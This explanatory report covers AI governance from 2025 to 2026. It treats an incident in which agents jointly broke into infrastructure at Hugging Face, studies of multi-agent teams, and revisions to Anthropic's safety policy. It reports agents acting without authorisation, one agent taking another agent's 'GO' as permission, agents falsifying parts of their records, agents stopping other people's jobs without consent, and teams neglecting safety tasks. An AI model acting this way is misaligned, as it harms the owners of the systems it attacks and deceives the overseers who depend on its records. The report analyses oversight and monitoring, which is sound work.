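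The outside investigation was narrow. Three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. Most public information about those safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI.

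### Oversight, transparency and accountability over a long task

Human oversight is simplest when a system makes one decision at a time, as when a bank employee reviews a loan decision before it takes effect. If an agent takes one action a minute for eight hours, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each action, the review takes four hours. Ten such agents would require 40 hours of review every working day. In practice people will approve actions without reading them, or review only a few.

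The ability to stop a system still has a clear meaning, but with agents it protects people only if somebody finds out in time to use it. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on the day of the alert, but it hadn't known for more than a week before then that it needed to. The company says its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

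Delegation also makes it less clear who can give permission. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent noted in its reasoning that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Oversight used to mean that a person could intervene, but with groups of agents it also requires that an agent can distinguish a person's approval from another agent's.

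Transparency has changed more. For a system that makes decisions, it mostly meant explaining a result to the person affected. For an agent, a record of its actions is often more useful. In the July incident, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the agents, and relied heavily on AI models that they call "often-unreliable" to read them. They estimate that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI services. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only in small tests. Transparency now depends on keeping records that agents can't alter and being able to read them.

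Even perfect records of individual agents may not reveal that the agents are coordinating. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* worried that no single transcript would make this obvious. A staff member might receive alerts about hundreds of agents, each with a summary by another AI model, and still miss what the group was doing.

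Accountability has kept its meaning best. The OECD's principle ties it to the roles of those who build and run AI systems. This approach is durable, but it leaves others to settle what those roles are. The principle plainly applied to OpenAI, which had built the models, launched the agents and designed the test setup. It is harder to apply when a developer, a business customer and a user each control part of what an agent does. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a topic for future work.

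### What governments have written about agents

Singapore moved early. On 22 January 2026 it launched a framework for agents, which builds on its general AI framework from 2020. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, sets out four kinds of measure:

- Organisations should choose suitable uses and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
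- They should define significant checkpoints at which a person has to approve what happens next.
- They should test agents and restrict them to approved services.
- They should inform and train the people who use agents.

Most of this reinterprets old properties. The checkpoints make human oversight something a busy employee could manage, and the ministry warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. The limits on tools and data come closest to a new requirement, because they reduce the damage a badly behaved system can do, while older lists mainly describe how well a system should behave.

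Singapore published version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 20 May, after hearing from more than 60 organisations. *Agentic AI*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, reports that the new version kept the same four parts and added a discussion of risks that arise when many agents interact. The framework has a section on these risks. The update came four months after the first version and seven weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. That pace is closer to Anthropic's than to the OECD's. A general text can therefore keep up with technology if one agency controls it and no treaty partner has to agree, as Bennett Moses's argument for agencies would suggest. However, the framework is only guidance, and its quick revision is not evidence that companies follow it.

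In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to FDD's think-tank brief *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agент security and identity. NIST also set deadlines of 9 March for comments on securing agents and 2 April for comments on a paper about agent identity, according to a note to clients from the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

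Identity is the most interesting of these subjects for a property list. When a bank had only one credit-scoring program, it was clear which program had refused a loan. If thousands of agents act on a shared service, a reliable identity for each could let people trace an action to the agent's owner. NIST would then be adding a technical requirement to keep an old property, accountability, workable.

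On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The draft focuses on attacks against agents, indexes them separately, and is open for comment until 18 December. The previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), appeared in March 2025, so NIST revised the details in about 20 months, while the property itself, security, did not have to change. The taxonomy would have helped with only part of the Hugging Face incident, because it covers attacks on agents and in that incident the agents were the attackers.

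| Guidance | Old properties applied to agents | New requirement or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework, January and May 2026 | oversight, accountability, transparency | limits on tools and data; risks from interacting agents |
| NIST's standards initiative, February 2026 | security, accountability | identity for agents; shared protocols |
| NIST's draft taxonomy, November 2026 | security | an index of attacks on agents |

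Other governments have worked on narrower problems. France's data protection authority published a note on agents and personal data. In Australia, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for the government on agents that work across organisational boundaries. The main OECD and EU texts, by contrast, date from 2024. The OECD's principles apply to agents in the same broad way that the 2019 version applied to chatbots. The EU AI Act still depends on a system's intended purpose, which CERRE warned can be hard to identify for an agent.

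### Did any threshold name this risk beforehand?

Between them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already defined levels for most of the relevant risks: autonomous cyberattacks, models that get around oversight, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

Defenders of thresholds could say that the incident combined dangers that companies had foreseen, but the threshold definitions describe the ability or position of a single model, and part of the danger in July came from the group. OpenAI writes that pooling their work took the agents "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Wijk and colleagues found the same, and report that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that originated with it.

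Some invented numbers show how a test of a single model can miss this. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw each time it tries. A tester who runs it ten times will see a success with a probability of 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, and will probably conclude that the model lacks the ability. If 1,200 agents try, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or 99.8%. If they share a message board, one success is enough for all of them. (The calculation treats the attempts as independent. Copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways, so the real figure would be lower.)

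Thresholds can also apply too late, because safeguards that begin at release do not protect a company from an attack that starts inside another company's laboratory. Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" rating calls for adequate safeguards before release, but the model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections it gives customers. It later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests.

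The OECD's principle on safety and security covers a system's whole lifecycle, including internal testing, so it did not have this gap. But the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May could not have used it to determine whom to inform or which tests to stop.

### Experiments on groups of agents

A single incident, driven mostly by one unusually persistent model, can't show how groups of agents usually behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams under controlled conditions. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model and working towards the same goals.

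In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, so the lowest possible average cost was (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, and the researchers measured whether they favored safety or savings.

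In a second task, agents built a news recommender that could attract more readers by promoting misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' safety scores were than those of single agents. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second.

| Claude model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
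|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A single agent's good result is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave, and a team's good result on one task may not carry over to another.

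The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers kept to their own parts of the job, tested the finished program less often, and were less likely to fix a danger they noticed. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across all five models. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to about 4 points. Diffusion of responsibility explained the recommender results less well.

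Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, the specification alone helped modestly by making the agents more cautious, but it didn't make them test more. For property lists, this suggests that stating an aim works better when someone also has the job of achieving it. However, the evidence comes only from Claude models and from tasks that forced a conflict between safety and business goals.

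Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people, as when several patients' agents use one clinic's calendar. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. These were the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another:

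| Setting | Measure | One agent for everybody | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a clinic calendar | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team. A group can do badly even when no agent misbehaves. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents did interfere with others, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

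Remedies that worked in one setting could fail in another. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead place group orders made almost no difference. A check that forced an agent to read its messages before it paid did help with group orders. With better instructions, the clinic teams booked more successfully than the single agent. A government standard requiring a lead agent would therefore mandate a control that works only in some settings.

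*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) most clearly separates individual from group behaviour. Groups of nine agents sent requests to two resources, A and B, and could finish all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. Each agent received a number, which was the same for all nine members of a group in one condition and different for each member in the other. The complete set of prompts was identical in both conditions. For one model, a test of individual choices alone would have found almost no difference between the conditions, because the agents chose A 160 and 158 times out of 216. Yet nine of the 24 groups with different numbers finished every job, while none of the 24 groups with a shared number did.

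### What should a threshold measure?

A company could respond by testing teams as well as single models. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a study of route choice, recommends testing populations of agents for much the same reason. Such tests are expensive, since running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. There are also far too many possible teams to test every one. A company can test only the arrangements it thinks of, and OpenAI had not arranged its July agents into a team.

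Property lists are more flexible here because "AI system" can refer to one agent or a whole team. This works when one organisation runs the team. But when patients' agents compete for appointments, for example, each agent may serve its own user faithfully while nobody runs the group. It is then hard to say whose system should be safe or who should be responsible for it. Paliskara and colleagues point out that such groups can form on their own, without a lead.

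Another option is to base safeguards on what agents do. After the incident, OpenAI began requiring that written reasoning be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are given tools in training or testing. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an if-then commitment, but its trigger is behaviour, so it can apply to one agent or to 1,200 without anyone first deciding which to assess. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol will mean less as people forget that model. The 30-minute limit should stay useful for longer, provided the monitoring can detect misconduct by a group of agents from records that each show only part of it.

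## 2025 to 2026: revisions driven by competition and politics

OpenAI tightened its monitoring because of what its agents had done, but many other revisions in 2025 and 2026 had little to do with new technology. Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because of what rivals and governments were doing, and the White House and the EU changed their texts for political reasons.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

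Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a distinction between its own plans, which it intends to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and its recommendations for the whole industry.

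| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | a strong argument that individuals and small teams get no significant help | yes, without a guarantee |
| New chemical and biological weapons | apply such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security | it makes no forecast |
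| Sabotage by AI systems | describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | yes, without a guarantee |
| Automated research | security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests, outside review | a strong argument covering top-tier states, the company's own staff and the AI itself | it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk |

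The gap between what Anthropic considers necessary and what it promises is therefore widest for some of the most dangerous models.

The "strong argument" replaced the higher AI Safety Levels. In March 2025, less than two months before it first used its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to define ASL-4 in advance because it had decided that thresholds do not naturally fall into levels. As GovAI notes, the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, so the argument replaced little that had been specified.

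Anthropic outlines what such an argument would contain. An argument about sabotage could at first rest on evidence that the model isn't capable enough to carry it out. Once a model can automate research, the argument must allow for the possibility that AI systems did much of the underlying analysis and manipulated the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should decide, ideally under national regulation. For now, Anthropic's own leaders judge its case.

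Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months to cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even when rivals' models are just as dangerous, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information.

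The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals such as finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. These goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower them simply because it can't reach them.

### Which of the reasons were technical

Anthropic attributed the rewrite partly to problems with measurement. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

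Anthropic's other reasons concern governments and rivals. It had hoped that governments would be helping to put safeguards in place by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but it writes that policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It also argued that if it paused alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen, so it was preparing for a problem it expected.

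Security belongs partly to both groups. Anthropic cites RAND, a research institute that grades the security of model weights. RAND considers its top level, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. But the standard Anthropic moved from its commitments to its recommendations was SL4, one level lower. RAND's judgment is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't show that SL4 was out of reach.

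Under the 2024 policy, when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied stronger safeguards, as it did for Claude Opus 4. The measurement problem led Anthropic to rewrite the policy and give up its promise only because the next safeguards would be far more demanding and it couldn't count on its rivals to adopt them.

The best evidence that competition drove this change is in an appendix to version 3.0. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can automate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The tests would be just as immature in that case, so only the lack of competition explains why the promise to wait returns.

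### Clauses that depend on competitors

The old promise had an escape clause, which GovAI traces back to the first version. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause.

| Policy | What another developer must be doing | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, for example | loosen its restrictions, if AI would help to prevent the catastrophe |
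| Anthropic, 2024 | passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards | lower its safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | developing or releasing a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards | adjust its safeguards, under three conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | nothing | follow its own plan, and do more if it has a clear lead or all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards |

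Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a competitor has acted this way. It must then judge that looser safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it would allow safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful.

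The condition on overall risk has a different weakness. Suppose six companies each calculate that loosening their safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, and each considers this too small to matter. If all six do it, the chance rises by 1.2 points. Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without public notice, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards.

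Anthropic's 2026 version reversed the default. Previously, the company started with strict safeguards and could relax them if it learned that a rival was being careless. Now it starts with a more modest plan and has to do more only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic says that in many cases it will not know enough to tell, and that uncertainty now leaves the looser standard in place instead of the strict one. If even one competitor is careless, Anthropic does not have to match the careful ones, although it still promises a significant effort to copy any major improvement that would cost it no more than it cost the rival.

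### The argument over the dropped promise

GovAI's assessment gives the views of two researchers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning to the public and to governments, and a report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release would not get the same reaction. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding similar reports.

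GovAI reports that harsher critics say Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. Some dispute the company's description of the promise as only implied. The timing supports their case, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before ever having to pause. But anyone who had read the escape clause knew the promise had limits.

Anthropic argues in its defence that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but chose to be open about the difficulty. GovAI reports the further justification that burdensome thresholds gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. GovAI accepts that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will keep, and values the new reports, particularly because they cover models used only inside the company.

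This is a good argument for withdrawing a promise that Anthropic did not expect to keep, but it doesn't explain why the company put so little in its place. GovAI suggests minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval for models above a certain capability, neither of which would require Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued.

The temptation to understate risk also remains. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. This is a useful check, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

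### The instruction to cut subjects from NIST's framework

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under a heading on free speech and American values, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. This was a "recommended policy action", not a law or an executive order, but NIST treats it as an assignment and included it in a list of the agency's tasks in March 2026 (NIST, 2026).

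In 2023 NIST had said it would update the framework in response to evolving technology, international standards and users' experience. None of these explains the July 2025 instruction. Fourteen months earlier, the United States and the other governments behind the OECD's principles had revised them to mention misinformation. Generative AI had not become less able to produce misinformation since then, but the US government had changed.

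The revision has been slow. In June 2026, NIST still offered the 2023 edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework* for download, with a notice on the page that it was under revision. In August, thirteen months after the instruction, NIST described the new version as "in progress". Meanwhile, it had kept adding to the framework, publishing an outline in April 2026 for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

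The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI may well survive, since none of them names a banned subject, though fairness, with harmful bias managed, comes closest. The cuts would mainly affect the more detailed advice, such as a part of the "govern" function that asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce. By the test of conduct, these cuts would remove something from the text, although the framework is voluntary and nobody can strictly breach it.

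The future of the 2024 profile on generative AI is less clear. Its twelve risks include environmental effects and damage to information integrity, but the White House mentioned only the framework. If NIST leaves the profile unchanged, American developers will still have official advice on false information, but it will be in an annex to a framework that no longer mentions the subject.

### A new name for AI

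On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this replacement as the order's purpose. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

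NIST complied by the next afternoon, changing the title of a web page it had created in 2017 to *Super intelligence*, although the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. In November, NIST also used the new name for its workshop on incidents, held in May, four months before the order.

Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability, but the federal term covers much less capable systems. A framework for bank examiners from the OCC (2026), which supervises America's national banks, applies it to software for credit decisions, payments and customer service. The properties listed under the new name are familiar, including human oversight, accountability, privacy and transparency.

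The new name doesn't change which conduct complies with a text, so it neither clarifies nor weakens the requirements. But Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes a terminology problem for companies' governance programmes, which now have to match their own documents to federal ones that use a different word. She adds that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

A new definition could matter much more, because if lawmakers adopted one that was broader or narrower than the current one, every duty that depends on it would cover different systems, even if the duties themselves did not change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition, a period that ended on 28 November.

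Politics and technology can also shape the same document. In October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. The document uses the new name throughout, and NIST's contribution came from its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

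The content, however, reflects what agents can now do. It defines a control incident as "one or more" agents taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. That definition fits the break-in at Hugging Face three months earlier, including the involvement of a group of agents.

### Postponing the EU AI Act

The EU postponed its duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, for more practical reasons. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies need to show compliance. The European Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses, which had complained that EU rules made it harder to compete. In November 2025 it proposed that the duties begin by December 2027 for the listed uses and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement became law in 2026,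 when the EU amended the Act.

Under the proposed date, job applicants rejected by a supermarket's chatbot would have to wait up to sixteen more months for the Act's protections for high-risk uses. Comparing the text of the high-risk duties before and after would not reveal this delay, because a postponement can stop duties from governing decisions without changing their wording. The delay also affected the older part of the Act, since the duties that grew out of the 2019 guidelines had not yet taken effect, while those on general-purpose models had.

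### Who can change each text

Company policies are mainly vulnerable to competition, because the company that makes a promise also bears the burden of keeping it and can withdraw it. Public lists are mainly vulnerable to changes of government, though some are much more vulnerable than others. A single US administration can tell NIST what to delete. It can also ignore the OECD's principles, but it needs other governments' agreement to delete anything from them. In the EU, the Parliament and the member states had to approve the delay the Commission proposed.

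The two pressures also overlap. Anthropic cited the political climate as a reason for weakening its policy, and the Commission cited the competitiveness of European companies. A company has less room to weaken a commitment in response to a rival when the law requires the same thing. GovAI points out that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much the same information as the regular reports on catastrophic risk that California now requires. Anthropic could drop the Risk Reports from its policy with its board's approval, but it would still have to give California most of the information in them.

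## 2023 to November 2026: the threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other, and in November 2026 it told prospective investors that it had met that threshold. An AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger sooner, including some that nobody yet knows how to test for.

| Version | What counts as crossing |
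|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | early signs that a model can copy itself and keep itself running |
| 2.0, October 2024 | a model can fully replace an "entry-level remote-only Researcher", or bring about "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling |
| 2.1, March 2025 | the same two abilities, now as separate thresholds |
| 3.0, February 2026 | a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
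| 3.1, April 2026 | "double the rate of progress" expected without much help from AI, or models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | double both that expected rate and "the fastest rate of extended progress" seen without much help from AI, or the same replacement of staff |

### From self-copying to research

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, early signs that a model could copy itself, which the company called autonomous replication, would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint that required only more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the dangers, and it no longer thought that self-copying at that level justified ASL-3. The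 change weakened the policy, and it came from a different view of the danger rather than a new kind of model.

Anthropic added the threshold for AI research in the same revision. The company feared that AI progress could become too fast for anyone to evaluate the new risks, and thought that automated AI research might give early warning of automated research in other fields.

The 2024 wording combined two different abilities, since a model that can do a junior researcher's job may be far from able to transform the whole field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) separated them. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. If a model could cause dramatic acceleration, Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft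 by state-level attackers, and probably a written case as well.

Anthropic could rule out both abilities with a simpler test. A model was below both thresholds if it couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The test could rule out the abilities only while models failed it. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic was relying on assessments it described as "more subjective than we would like". It still decided, on 10 February 2026, that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

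Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the entry-level threshold and kept a much higher one, although it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. The practical loss was small, since Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 protections because of biological weapons, and its new sabotage threshold covered much of what the written case would have discussed. But the company dropped the threshold just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it.

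### The arithmetic of double progress

Progress in effective compute multiplies from year to year, so two years of progress in one year means squaring the annual gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows the calculation. To its estimates of yearly growth from computation (4.2) and algorithms (2.8), Anthropic added a factor of roughly 3 for improvements after the main training:

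4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

35 × 35 = 1,225

Anthropic rounded the result to about 1,000, so a model would cross the threshold if effective compute grew about a thousandfold in a year, or if the company projected that it would.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses smaller numbers. If computation and algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, effective compute rises ninefold. At double that rate, it would rise about 81-fold in a year. The ninefold gain is only an example, so the footnote doesn't lower the threshold from 1,000 to 81.

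The footnote also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.0 could be read either way, so Anthropic clarified the wording in April. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the difference with a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' work and on the computation available for experiments. In that model, researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate of algorithmic progress, and nine times as fast to triple it.

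Combining this model with the footnote's example gives the following figures. Growth in computation stays at threefold a year throughout.

| Speed of researchers' work | Gain from algorithms in a year | Gain in effective compute | Rate of progress compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| 2 times normal | about 4.7-fold | about 14-fold | about 1.2 |
| 4 times normal | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 |
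| 9 times normal | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 |

Under the mistaken reading, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold when AI doubled its researchers' output, even though progress would have been only about 20% faster. The clarification therefore greatly changed the threshold's meaning for anyone who had read the February text that way, but not for those who had read it as Anthropic says it intended.

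Cotra adds that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling progress at Anthropic now requires researchers to work about ten times as fast. That speedup is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams waste effort on coordination. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

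Such reports deserve some caution. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that an earlier figure, a fourfold productivity gain, was very unlikely, at least if it meant that an hour of work with AI was worth four hours without it. By the table above, even a true fourfold gain would have left Anthropic well short of the threshold.

### The July question: progress that AI drives but does not speed up

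Version 3.1 compared the actual rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. Under this comparison, AI can count as doubling the rate of progress even if progress is no faster than before. This would happen if chips became scarce and good ideas harder to find, so that progress without AI would fall by half, but AI made up the difference.

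Anthropic decided in July 2026 that AI should not count as meeting the threshold if it is only offsetting a slowdown, because there may then be good reason to expect steady progress. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. Version 3.4 therefore requires progress to be double the expected rate and double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

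In these invented cases, the fastest earlier rate was a ninefold gain a year, and AI is responsible for any increase over the rate without it:

| Expected gain without AI | Actual gain | Doubled under version 3.1? | Doubled under version 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 81-fold | yes | yes |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | yes | no |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | yes | no |
| 27-fold | 81-fold | no | no |

In the third case, progress is well above the old record and AI is responsible for most of it, but version 3.4 still doesn't count it.

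Anthropic also changed a less prominent condition. In April, the trend only had to be one that "could lead to" even greater acceleration, but since July it must seem likely to. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross, so by the test of conduct they weakened the policy. They took effect on 8 July, one week before the date Anthropic used for the assessment in its August risk report. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the main change, but it made the change just as it was nearing the threshold.

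The new baseline can also rise, whereas the 2025 wording fixed it at the average pace for 2018 to 2024. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index nearly doubled in speed around the time reasoning models arrived. If Anthropic treats that faster period as one without significant help from AI, doubling its pace could mean almost four times the earlier pace, at least on that index.

The older wording defined dramatic acceleration by growth in effective compute alone, so, read literally, a year of unusually heavy spending on chips could have counted even if AI did none of the research. Since April 2026, the definition has also required it to be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling.

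### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems.

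The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate of just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

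The public statement was accurate if one takes 1.97 at face value, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, which gave it some reason to put the figure below 2, but it still had no good reason to keep from the public that the true figure might already be above 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. It also finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Both can be true because METR treats the threshold as an early warning that should come before the risk is high.

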